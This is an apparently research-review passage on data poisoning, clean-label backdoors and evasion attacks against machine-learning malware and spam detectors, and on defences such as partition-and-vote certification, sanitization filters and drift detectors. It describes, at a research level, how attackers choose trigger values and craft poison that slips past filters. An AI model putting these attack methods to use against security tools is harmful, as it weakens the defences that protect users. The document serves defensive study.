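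Pseudo-labelling can reinforce a detector's errors, because a wrong label makes the next detector more confident in the same mistake and it then assigns more labels of that kind. On the APIGraph apps, ADAPT raised XGBoost's false positive rate from 0.97 to 2.26 percent. The researchers link this increase to harmless apps that received malware labels, a problem that worsened after about four years. An older self-labelling method, Adaptive Random Forest, did far worse on the 2018 Windows data, flagging 92 percent of benign files.

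Those errors arose without an attacker. An attacker could add to them with disguised malware that the current detector confidently labels benign, because ADAPT would then train the next detector on that label. In Košťál and Jureček's simulation, a small share of such mislabelled files made the new detector miss most disguised malware, which suggests the harm could be serious. Alam and colleagues leave defences against poisoning to future work.

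A few human labels can help a great deal if the team chooses the files well. In a separate test on the Drebin apps, XGBoost missed 47.7 percent of malware when analysts labelled 50 random files a month, but only 29.0 percent when they labelled the 50 files the detector was least certain about. Adding ADAPT lowered this only to 27.8 percent. In the main experiment, XGBoost missed more malware, 41.2 percent, even with correct labels for every file, although the researchers tuned the two setups separately. Antivirus engines probably also disagree about many of the uncertain files, and a rule requiring agreement would discard those.

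### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method with a proof of how much poison a detector can survive, which none of the limits above provides. The method keeps every sample but limits how much influence each one has.

The team splits its training data into k parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every new file. A hash, a fixed calculation on the sample itself, determines which part each sample goes into, so adding a sample never moves the others. Each sample trains only one model, so inserting or removing a sample can change only one vote.

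Let n1 be the number of votes for the winning label and n2 the number for the other. If there is a tie, the label with the smaller number wins, so with benign as 0 and malicious as 1, ties go to benign. The verdict is certain to stay the same as long as the number of inserted or removed samples is no greater than

⌊(n1 − n2 − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the losing label would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The division by two is there because a switched vote both lowers n1 and raises n2.

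Suppose a team has 100,000 samples and chooses k = 50, so each model trains on about 2,000. If 40 models call a file benign and 10 call it malicious, the verdict withstands 15 changes to the training data, because 15 switched votes produce a tie of 25 to 25 and ties go to benign. A 40 to 10 verdict of malicious withstands only 14. Altering a sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The benign verdict therefore withstands 15 planted files but only 7 altered ones.

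The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned samples contain, so it covers the worst case, in which a single bad sample among 2,000 controls the whole model. That will rarely happen, so the real tolerance for poisoning is probably higher.

Fifteen samples out of 100,000 is still very few. The method would protect against an attack like the one on TikTok, where five planted copies could change at most five votes. It gives no guarantee against the backdoors that Severi and colleagues planted by poisoning 1 percent of the data, which here would be 1,000 samples. Even a unanimous vote can withstand changes to only about half of the models' votes, so to tolerate 1,000 poisoned samples the team would need about 2,000 models, each trained on 50 samples.

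### More votes, weaker models

Increasing k adds votes but leaves each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals that the method provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

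| Images | Models (k) | Samples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
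| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting corrects many individual errors. With 3,000 models, an individual digit classifier was right only half the time, but the vote was right 93 percent of the time. More models gave more protection on digits because digits are easy to learn from a few examples. On the harder images, the larger numbers of models reduced accuracy and the typical guarantee, because weak models disagree and the winning label leads by fewer votes.

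The proof creates another problem for malware detection because its guarantee applies to any inserted samples, including correctly labelled examples of new malware. Suppose the models wrongly classify a new kind of malware as benign by 40 votes to 10. The team could add 15 correctly labelled examples of it and the verdict would still be benign. Many malware families in EMBER2024 have five files or fewer, and five files can change at most five of the 50 votes. All the samples remain in the training data, but the detector loses much of its ability to learn from rare ones.

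Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that no method can avoid this kind of trade-off. They conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. They prove this for several simplified tasks. With N = 100,000 and n = 2,000, the limit would be around 50, up to a constant factor, and partition and vote can guarantee at most 25. The conjecture concerns individual inputs, so if a disguise takes many examples to learn, a small amount of poison would be enough to make the detector misclassify it.

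On this view, a detector gains protection by learning more from each sample. Wang and colleagues did this with altered copies of the training images, which doubled the number of poisoned samples that the method provably tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. This is harder with malware because, as Alam and colleagues note, randomly changed features may describe a program that no longer works or is no longer malicious.

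The trade-off is much milder if the team trusts the samples and doubts only their labels. Every model can then learn general features from the whole collection without labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, 1,000 models trained this way kept 89.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the method tolerated 392 wrong labels for at least half of the images. A security team can rarely trust its samples, since attackers write many of the files.

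### Backdoors and later versions

Researchers disagree about whether partition and vote stops backdoors. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, argue that it does not, because the attacker also alters the file the detector judges. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says the defense covers backdoors, provided that the trigger pattern would not fool the models without poisoning.

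Both positions are consistent with the proof. The guarantee compares a poisoned and an unpoisoned set of models on the same file, which contains the pattern. It is useful only if the unpoisoned models would have caught that file. Severi and colleagues' clean detector did catch such files, but it was trained on 600,000 files, and models trained on small parts of the data may be easier to fool.

PECAN removes the need for that assumption. Before counting a model's vote, it checks whether any change to a limited number of the file's features could alter the model's answer. If it cannot rule this out, the model abstains. The number of tolerated changes becomes

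⌊(N1 − N2 − N3 − t) / 2⌋

where N1 and N2 are the confirmed votes for the winning and losing labels and N3 is the number of abstentions. If a file receives 40 votes for malicious and 10 for benign, and 8 of the first group and 2 of the second abstain, the guarantee falls from 14 changes to 6. If the formula gives exactly zero, the verdict is still safe from evasion within the same feature limit, as long as the training data are clean.

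Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on images and on malware from EMBER. PECAN cut the average success rate of Severi and colleagues' attack from 66.4 to 2.2 percent. This result is the most direct evidence that partitioning can work on security data. But the guarantee holds only when the attacker changes no more features than the check allows, and many abstentions can leave a file with no guarantee.

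Other researchers have tried to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proposes using each sample to train several models, following a fixed pattern. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading labels and reports improvements of around 12 to 27 percent over the best earlier results. A detector that chooses only between malicious and benign would gain nothing from a second round, because the vote would be between the same two labels. The method could help a model that sorts malware into families.

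More models may not be necessary. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bad labels it would take to take over a model, instead of assuming that one is enough. On CIFAR-10, ten models then withstood up to 26.5 percent more wrong labels, in the median, than 1,000 models did. With ten models instead of 50, each model in the 100,000-sample example would train on 10,000 samples instead of 2,000. But the result covers only wrong labels, and the calculation is best suited to an idealised neural network of unlimited width.

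Teams can also divide the features instead of the samples. In *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd train each model on all the samples but only some of their features. Every model can then learn from a rare family, although it uses less of each file. One guarantee covers evasion, backdoors and poisoning together, if the attacker alters only a few features. Zhang and colleagues object that this approach considers changes to existing training samples but not the insertion of new ones, which an attacker can do by uploading files to a shared repository.

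For many security teams, the shortage of malware samples is the more immediate obstacle. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) warns that this shortage may make it impractical to split the data into many parts. The Drebin collection that Alam and colleagues used has 2,187 malicious apps in its training year, so splitting them among 50 models would give each about 44. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation* also reports that another defence, Nested Training, has been tried on network traffic and malware classifiers, where it used a lot of resources and made the models less accurate.

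## Can a filter tell poisoned samples from new attacks?

Filters can only partly distinguish poisoned samples from new attacks. They catch poison that looks strange, but attackers can make effective poison that looks ordinary, and genuine new malware often looks strange too. One recent filter for security data reduces this problem by inspecting only the samples labelled benign.

### Three ways to inspect a sample

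A simple filter measures how far each sample lies from the centre of its class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe how it works. The team averages the features of all samples labelled malicious to get one centre, and does the same for the benign samples. It then calculates a score for every sample,

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

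where x is the sample's list of features and μ_y is the centre of the class that its label y names. The team discards the samples with the highest scores, for example the top 5 percent of each class, and trains on the rest. The reasoning is that poison resembling clean data would barely change the model, so an attacker has to plant samples that differ from it.

A filter with a fixed 5 percent quota discards that much of the data even when nobody has attacked. More flexible filters can also discard clean data. The poison filter in *TraceGuard* (2026), designed for collections of captioned images, removed 5 to 10 percent of the examples from clean single-source collections and 20 percent from a clean mixture of several sources. Malware data also come from many sources, but nobody has shown that the same figures apply there.

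Another kind of filter compares each sample's label with the labels of similar samples. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a version that corrects labels instead of deleting samples. It finds each training sample's k nearest neighbours in feature space and, if a large enough share of them have the other label, gives the sample that label too. According to the paper, this can relabel genuine samples where the two classes overlap, but the errors should affect both classes about equally. That is doubtful for malware, which often imitates benign software while the reverse is rare, so most of the errors would probably relabel malware as benign.

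A third filter, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how adding a sample to the training data affects the model's errors. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed it for SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). To test an email, they draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from a trusted pool. They train SpamBayes on the 20 messages, train it again with the email added, and count how many more of the 50 test messages it gets wrong. They repeat this five times with new random draws and reject the email if the average increase in errors is large.

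In a small trial, this method caught all the attack emails, which were spam messages stuffed with ordinary words, and rejected none of 120 normal spam messages. Adding one attack email made SpamBayes misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for a normal spam message. Even a normal message can noticeably increase errors when the training set has only 20 messages, so the team needs examples of both attack emails and normal messages to set the threshold.

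The method failed against spam designed to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid. The attack emails contain words that the attacker expects in the bid, but the trusted messages include nothing like the bid, so the test detects no unusual harm. A backdoor should escape the test for the same reason, since it barely changes a detector's accuracy on ordinary files.

### A new malware family and a poisoned file

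Suppose a detector scores each program from 0 to 10 on its use of encryption and on its network activity. Known malware averages (8, 2) and benign software averages (2, 2). The team discards any program more than 4 units from the average of its class.

An attacker gets a harmless program at (3, 2) labelled as malicious. Its distance from the malware centre is 5, so the filter removes it. Then a new malware family appears that uses less encryption and more network traffic. Analysts correctly label a sample at (5, 6) as malicious. Its distance from the malware centre is √(3² + 4²), which is also 5, so the filter removes it too.

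The team could separate these two files by also measuring their distance from the benign centre, which is 1 for the poisoned program and 5 for the new malware. But if the malware's author disguises it as ordinary software, its features might move to (3, 2). It would then have the same features and label as the poisoned program, and the team could not use them to tell which file is mislabelled.

The other two filters do no better. If all the files near (3, 2) are benign, the nearest-neighbour filter relabels both programs as benign. This corrects the harmless program's label but mislabels the malware, and mislabelled malware of this kind made Košťál and Jureček's detector miss most disguised files. Reject On Negative Impact checks how training on each program affects the detector's results on trusted files, which include no member of the new family. Training on the disguised malware therefore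 brings no measurable benefit, and any benign programs near (3, 2) that the detector starts to flag count against including it.

Filters treat unusual samples as suspect, and because new and disguised attacks are unusual, filters tend to discard them. A team might accept that loss if filters reliably removed poisoned samples, but filters do so only if those samples are unusual too.

### Poison that looks ordinary

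Koh and colleagues designed poisoned samples to pass filters. They tested five filters, one at a time, each set to remove 5 percent of each class, and added poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data. On a collection of Enron emails, the error rate of a simple spam classifier rose from 3 to 24 percent despite the filters. None of the older attacks they tried got past these filters.

Some filters look for isolated samples, so the researchers placed the poisoned samples close together. Other filters measure each sample's distance from a class centre, which a few samples can hardly move. To evade these, the researchers searched for the most harmful samples within the permitted distance. They also proved that for two common types of linear model, under some conditions, repeating two distinct samples can do as much damage as a more varied set of the same size.

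These attackers had the unusual advantage of knowing the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test data. The poisoned emails were also only lists of word counts, and a person reading them might have noticed that they made no sense. But the result shows that a filter's success against existing attacks is little evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who knows about the filter.

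One of the five filters discards samples that lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A large new malware family can pass this filter because its files are close to one another, and so can a coordinated batch of poison. In a family of five files or fewer, at least one of each file's five nearest neighbours must come from outside the family. Nearly half of the families in EMBER2024 are that small, and the filter will tend to remove their files unless they resemble other samples.

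Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on Windows malware in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They planted clean-label backdoors in 1 percent of a training set of 120,000 files. Each backdoor was a pattern of values in up to 17 features that an attacker could plausibly change, and the tests varied only those values. They applied Isolation Forest, a filter that splits the data at random and flags as anomalies the samples that take few splits to separate from the rest. The table shows four of their eight ways to choose the values. In the columns headed "malware-like files", the attacker put the pattern into benign files that already resembled malware.

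| Values in the pattern | Attack success, random benign files | Poison removed | Attack success, malware-like files | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 77.7% | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 45.6% | 26.3% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Values that occur together in benign files | 46.9% | 0.1% | 86.9% | 0% |
| Values from typical benign files | 5.8% | less than 0.1% | 42.7% | 0% |

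The success rates are for detectors trained on all the poisoned files. With the rare values, the filter removed every poisoned file, which would have prevented the backdoor. With the more ordinary values, it removed few or none of them, although its settings let it discard twice as many files as the attacker had poisoned.

Blending in makes a backdoor less effective. The most typical values made the weakest backdoor, and every kind of pattern worked less well in randomly chosen files. But an attacker who chose the files carefully lost little by blending in. Combinations of values that already occur together in benign software still got about 87 percent of malware past the detector, and the filter found none of these combinations. Utomo and colleagues changed the features directly instead of building working programs, so real attackers might achieve less.

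### New attacks that look ordinary

New malware does not always stand out either. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) kept whole families of Android malware out of a detector's training data and used them to represent drift. They then examined these files and poisoned ones with CADE, a method for detecting drift. CADE trains a neural network to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers, so that files from the same family are close together. A new file that is far from every known family counts as drifting.

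The largest families formed clear groups, but many small ones did not. Both the new and the poisoned files were scattered throughout the space, so distance could not reliably identify either kind or tell them apart. A filter based on distance would have kept some of the poison, but it would also have kept some of the new malware, which weakens the claim that filters discard new attacks. The detector's accuracy on the new files was little better than guessing, so they were not easy cases that it already understood.

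Methods designed to recognise poison can also misclassify new samples. Yudin and colleagues tested one called DUBIOUS on network traffic. It caught 96 percent of the poisoned samples, but it was wrong on 32 percent of all samples, mostly because it flagged benign traffic. When they tested it with traffic from Gmail, an application missing from the training data, the error rate rose to 72 percent.

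Their own method does better by replacing some of a sample's important features with values from other samples and measuring how much the malware score changes. These replacements tend to break a file's backdoor pattern, which flips the verdict. In one network experiment, the score of poisoned samples changed by about 225 percent, compared with about 150 percent for the unfamiliar Gmail traffic and 25 to 75 percent for familiar traffic. On Android apps, the scores of poisoned files again changed the most, followed by those of new malware.

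This is the best evidence here that a test can separate poisoned samples from novel ones, but the test works only on a model that already contains the backdoor. A clean model has not learned the pattern, so breaking the pattern should have no special effect, and the test could miss the first batch of poisoned samples. The method is better suited to finding later samples that carry a known model's backdoor and keeping them out of the next training set.

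Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, measured how much clean data a filter can discard when screening Windows files for malware. They disguised malware by adding material from benign programs and simulated its arrival in a vendor's data feed. Three models inspected each file, one for its byte patterns, one for its text and libraries, and one for its structure, and the vendor accepted only files that passed all three. This stopped 95.6 percent of the most heavily disguised malware but kept only 84.5 percent of clean data.

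When the vendor trained on the disguised malware with correct labels, the detector's performance stayed stable. When the vendor labelled it as benign, the lightest disguise did the most damage, lowering the detection rate from 94.7 to 86.0 percent. Part of that drop came from a stricter threshold, since the false positive rate also fell, from 3.2 to 0.9 percent, and the detector still ranked malware above benign files almost as well as before. The heaviest disguise, which produced the 95.6 percent figure, lowered the detection rate only to 93.1 percent. For this kind of poison, correcting the labels would protect the detector as well as deleting the files, and the vendor would keep its examples of disguised malware.

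### Drift detectors select what filters remove

Security teams already use drift detectors to find unusual new files, which analysts label and the malware detector then trains on. The drift detector CADE uses the distance from a class centre, much like the simple filter does, but it selects the most distant files for training instead of removing them. If a team ran both, the filter could discard files that analysts had just labelled.

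A poisoner can exploit this design because unusual files get priority, but an evader has to get past a second check. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests attacks on drift detectors together with the malware classifiers they serve. A neural network classifies a month of new files, either 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. The drift detector then selects the most unusual files, usually 500, and analysts inspect those and block any malware they find. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector doesn't select it.

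The simulated attackers knew a tenth of the original training data and trained their own models on it. They used those models to compute a single change they could apply to any malware. They could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features of the Windows files, and could only increase their values. For poisoning, they made the same change to benign files, which analysts then correctly labelled benign and added to the training set.

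Larger changes to the malware were better at evading the classifier when it was used alone. On the Windows files, 77.7 percent of malware evaded it with a small change and 100 percent with a large one. When the classifier was combined with CADE, the evasion rate could fall as the change grew. Very large feature values are rare in the training data, so CADE's network placed the altered malware far from the benign centre, and the analysts saw it.

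Adding more poison could also make the attack less successful. CADE's network must reconstruct each file from its compressed version, so it has to keep different files apart. Yang and colleagues argue that the space near the benign centre fills up as poisoned files accumulate, and the network then moves files with the pattern further out. In one test on Windows files, the average distance of files with the pattern from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 when the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. In the matching test with a larger network, which has more room, the distance fell slightly. A team would need to check its own drift detector before relying on this effect.

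Transcendent, another drift detector, gave less protection against large changes. The version that Yang and colleagues attacked measures how far a file lies from the boundary between malicious and benign files. Malware that the attacker has moved far onto the benign side therefore scores like a typical benign file, even if it resembles no real program.

The study provides more evidence about evasion than about poisoning. The same change fooled the classifier without any poison, so poisoning could add little. In one Windows test, the attack's success rate against the classifier was 95.6 percent without poison and 91.3 percent with 1,000 poisoned files. The researchers also assumed that every file added in retraining was poisoned, so they did not test whether a drift detector can distinguish poison from genuinely new malware.

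### Inspecting only the benign samples

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, a later paper by Severi and a partly different group of colleagues, proposes a filter that inspects only samples labelled benign. The method assumes that attackers cannot change labels, so to make malware look benign they have to plant their pattern in benign samples. Every sample labelled malicious can therefore stay in the training set. The main advantage is that the filter cannot discard correctly labelled malware.

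The method has four steps.

1. A decision tree trained on the data identifies the most important features, because an effective backdoor usually relies on those. For network traffic, the researchers kept 4 of about 1,100.
2. A clustering algorithm uses these features to sort the benign samples into groups. Poisoned samples share a pattern, so they tend to gather in a few groups.
3. The team trains a model on the largest benign group and all the malicious samples. It measures the model's error on each remaining group, admits the groups with the lowest error, and retrains. Each round admits 5 percent of the groups, and the process stops at 80 percent.
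4. The team either deletes the remaining groups or neutralises them. To neutralise a sample, it overwrites the most important features with values drawn from admitted samples, which destroys the pattern and keeps the rest.

The researchers tested this on traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The table shows their results for a detector made of boosted decision trees, with accuracy given as an F1 score.

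| Poison | Attack success, no defence | After deleting | After neutralising | F1 after deleting | F1 after neutralising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Both options stopped most attacks, though neutralising let about 10 percent of them through at most poisoning levels. Neutralising also improved accuracy less consistently than the paper suggests. It raised the F1 score at two of the five levels and lowered it at the other three, for an average gain of about one point. However, it cut the average false positive rate from about 0.10 to 0.04 percent.

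The older filters tested on a neural network did much worse. Spectral Signatures, a method from image recognition, removed 1,000 samples from data that were 0.5 percent poison, and on average fewer than five of them were poisoned, about as many as in a random 1,000. The new method also did poorly with neural networks. After it deleted the suspect groups, the network's F1 score was only 46 to 65 percent, and between 11 and 32 percent of the poison remained.

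The samples lost are unusual benign ones rather than new malware. A newly released business application may form a small group with a high error, and the team would delete or overwrite it along with the poison. The detector may then raise false alarms about that application. The researchers decided separately how many groups to admit, and chose 80 percent because it worked well in their experiments.

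The assumption about labels also lets some poison through. The method would keep all of Lan and colleagues' AndroVenom apps, because antivirus engines label them as malicious. When the poison used a stealthier pattern that preserved the normal relationships in network traffic, 31 to 65 percent of it ended up in the admitted data. The paper notes that this pattern makes a weaker backdoor, so much of that poison may do little harm.

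An attacker who knew about the method could build the pattern from less important features, or place the poisoned samples in the largest group, which the method trusts from the start. The researchers expect both approaches to be difficult and to weaken the attack, but tested neither. Utomo and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their patterns made of ordinary combinations of values remained effective while resembling common benign software. However, they did not test those patterns against this method.

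## Why might less training data make evasion easier?

A detector trained on too few samples estimates only roughly how much each feature matters, and an attacker can exploit the errors. More samples of the same kind can correct these estimates. If the samples cover too narrow a range, the detector learns nothing about the features missing from them, and only adding new kinds of samples can fix this.

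### Noisy weights help the attacker

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a classifier can need far more training samples to resist evasion than to classify ordinary samples well. In their main model, each sample is a list of d numbers. One class, here malware, has its centre at θ, and the other, here benign software, has its centre at −θ. Each sample equals its class's centre plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ in every number. The attacker can shift every number by up to ε in either direction.

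A linear detector gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and flags the sample if the total is positive. The average score of a malicious sample is w·θ, where w is the list of weights. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each number by ε against the sign of its weight. This subtracts ε times the size of each weight, or ε‖w‖₁ in total, and leaves a margin of

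w·θ − ε‖w‖₁.

The developers do not know θ, so they estimate it by averaging the labelled samples, after reversing the signs of the benign ones. With n samples, each weight equals the correct value plus an error of about σ/√n. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in w·θ, but not in ‖w‖₁, which sums the absolute values of the weights. If the correct weight is 1, an error that changes it to either 6 or −4 gives the attacker more to subtract.

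If θ consists of 10,000 ones, the noise is 5 and ε is 0.5, the average malicious sample scores about 10,000, regardless of how many samples the developers averaged. The table shows how much of that score an attacker can remove.

| Training samples | Average size of a weight | Attacker can subtract | Margin | Accuracy on ordinary samples | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 20,300 | −10,300 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
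| 5 | 1.96 | 9,800 | 200 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 7,500 | 2,500 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 25 | 1.17 | 5,800 | 4,200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A detector trained on a single sample is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary samples. Individual scores average around 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so very few fall below zero. But the attacker can subtract twice the average score and evade the detector almost every time. With 25 samples, the margin is about six standard deviations above zero.

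If a restriction cut the training set from 25 samples to 5, accuracy under attack would fall from almost 100 percent to 56 percent, but a team that tested only ordinary samples would notice no loss. Cutting the set from 50,000 samples to 10,000 would make practically no difference, because even unlimited data would raise the margin only to 5,000. Losing samples therefore matters most where they are already scarce, as they are for small malware families.

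The calculation assumes that each sample has its own noise. If the 25 samples were copies of one program, averaging them would not reduce the errors, and the margin would still be −10,300. Averaging near-duplicates from a large malware family reduces the errors little, so removing them makes evasion only slightly easier, while removing the same number of unrelated files can make it much easier.

### From the example to the theorem

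Schmidt and colleagues' theorems cover noise of up to a constant times d^(1/4). At that level, one sample is enough to classify ordinary samples with at most 1 percent error. The number n needed to withstand the attack lies within these bounds:

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

where c and c′ are constants that the paper does not specify. Below the lower bound, every learning method is wrong about half the time under attack, no matter how much computing power it uses. Above the upper bound, simple averaging has at most 1 percent error under attack. For a fixed ε, a hundred times as many features therefore require roughly ten times as many samples to resist evasion, while one sample is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

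The worked example shows the mechanism but is not an instance of the full theorem. The upper bound applies only when ε is at most 0.25. At exactly 0.25, the one-sample detector still fails, with a margin of about −170 and 47 percent accuracy under attack. At this size, the lower bound is too weak to rule out a cleverer method that works with one sample, because the paper's exact formula gives a minimum error close to zero.

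The proof of the lower bound relies on the learner's best estimates of the two class centres being close to zero, because it can infer little from a few noisy samples. If every number in those estimates is smaller than ε, the attacker can shift both classes until they look the same to the learner, and no detector can separate them. The attacker uses one shift for all the malicious samples and does not need to tailor it to each file. The proof also covers a simple form of concept drift, in which the whole class moves by up to ε without anyone altering individual files.

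Experiments on images support the theory. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to resist small changes to CIFAR-10 images. It correctly classified about 87 percent of unaltered test images but only 47 percent of attacked ones, even though it correctly classified nearly all the attacked images in its training set. In tests using more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, adding training data continued to improve accuracy under attack well after accuracy on ordinary images had stopped improving.

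### What the model leaves out

The attacker in the model changes every feature slightly. Malware authors can usually change only some features, though by a lot, and they mostly add content because removing it may break the program. In the model, the attacker can also disguise both classes, although benign software rarely imitates malware. The model also assumes that there is only one kind of malware, that every label is correct and that nobody has poisoned the data. Schmidt and colleagues add that real data may contain less noise, and that developers who build prior knowledge into a detector may need fewer samples.

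The result also depends on the type of feature. In the paper's second model, every feature is either −1 or +1. A detector that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes any shift smaller than 1, and one sample is again enough to resist evasion. Many Android detectors use such features to record whether an app contains a certain permission or function call. But rounding would not protect them, because adding a permission changes that feature all the way from −1 to +1.

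The model therefore gives good reason to expect that a detector will lose resistance to evasion before it loses ordinary accuracy, but a security team can't use the model to work out how many training files it needs.

### Features that the training data lack

If a feature never occurs in the training data, extra samples without it do not help. With no examples of the feature to learn from, a linear model normally leaves its weight at zero, and a decision tree does not create a branch for it.

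Suppose a detector adds 3 points if an app contacts a known criminal server and 2 if it can send text messages, and flags apps that score 4 or more. A malicious app that does both scores 5. If its author switches to a new server, the app scores 2 and gets through. Training the detector on another thousand apps that contact the old server would not change this, but training it on a few correctly labelled apps that contact the new one might.

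New features are common in practice. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They described each app by the text strings it contains, such as permissions, function calls and web addresses, and initially trained on the apps from 2021. In the test period, from July 2022 to December 2024, 85 percent of the distinct strings had not appeared in the 2021 apps.

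That figure exaggerates how unfamiliar a typical app is, because a string found in one app counts as much as one found in thousands. Most detectors of this type use only a fixed list of strings chosen from the training data. A list of 10,000 covered 28 percent of the strings in the median app in the training year and 27 percent in the test period. The list therefore covered the new apps almost as well as the old ones, but it left out most of the median app's strings in both periods.

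Herzog and colleagues also replaced the fixed list with a text encoder so that the detector could use every string, including new ones. A text encoder is a general-purpose model that turns any string into numbers and gives similar strings similar numbers. The detector's F1 score on ordinary apps rose from 42.9 to 48.1 percent. The average success rate of five evasion attacks fell from 65 to 60 percent. Against the strongest attack, in which the attacker knew the model, the rate fell only from 97.1 to 96.5 percent.

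Using more features helped the detector handle ordinary change over time but did little against a well-informed attacker. This is only indirect evidence about restricting training data, because the experiment changed the features the detector could use, not the apps available for training.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar combinations

The attacks in that study inserted code from benign apps into malware. The detector could recognise many of the inserted features individually, so the unfamiliar part was their combination with malicious features. Linear models and simple neural networks add up the evidence from all features, as Herzog and colleagues explain, so enough benign features can cancel the malicious ones.

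If malware in the training data rarely contains those benign features, the detector isn't trained to discount them. Correctly labeled examples of disguised malware provide that training, and they made evasion harder in the experiments by Košťál and Jureček. The disguises also need to vary. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, found that training on diverse disguises protected against more attacks than training on a narrow set.

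A restriction can therefore leave plenty of malware in a detector's training data, including examples of every family, and still remove the combinations the detector needs to resist evasion.

### Unlabelled samples can supply part of the need

Resisting evasion takes more samples, but the extra samples don't necessarily need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for Schmidt and colleagues' model. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion.

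Carmon and colleagues use self-training, in which a first detector labels the remaining samples, as it does in ADAPT. In the worked example, a detector trained on one sample labels ordinary samples with over 99.9 percent accuracy. If it labelled 24 more, the average of all 25 would give almost the same margin as 25 samples labelled by analysts.

Let n₀ be the number of labelled samples needed for reasonable ordinary accuracy. When there are enough features, Carmon and colleagues prove that a detector has at most 0.1 percent error under attack if it learns from

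4 · n₀ε²√(d/n₀) labelled samples,

or from n₀ labelled samples together with

288 · n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones.

The second route requires 72 times as many samples according to these formulas, though the true difference may be smaller. But the number of labels no longer depends on ε or the number of features.

They also tested the idea on images. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and trained a network specifically to resist altered images. Its accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for a leading method that used only the labelled images. When they used the same extra images in ordinary self-training, the network classified 96.4 percent of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. So the extra data improved robustness only when the network was also trained to resist altered images.

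On the photographs of house numbers, 531,000 extra images without labels raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding their true labels raised it by at most one more point. If the same holds for malware, withholding doubtful labels but keeping the files would weaken a detector against evasion much less than discarding the files.

The unlabelled samples must also be relevant. Carmon and colleagues modelled a collection in which only a fraction α of the samples carry any information about the two classes. In their model, the number of relevant samples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If half the collection is irrelevant, the team needs twice as many relevant samples, so it needs four times as many samples in total.

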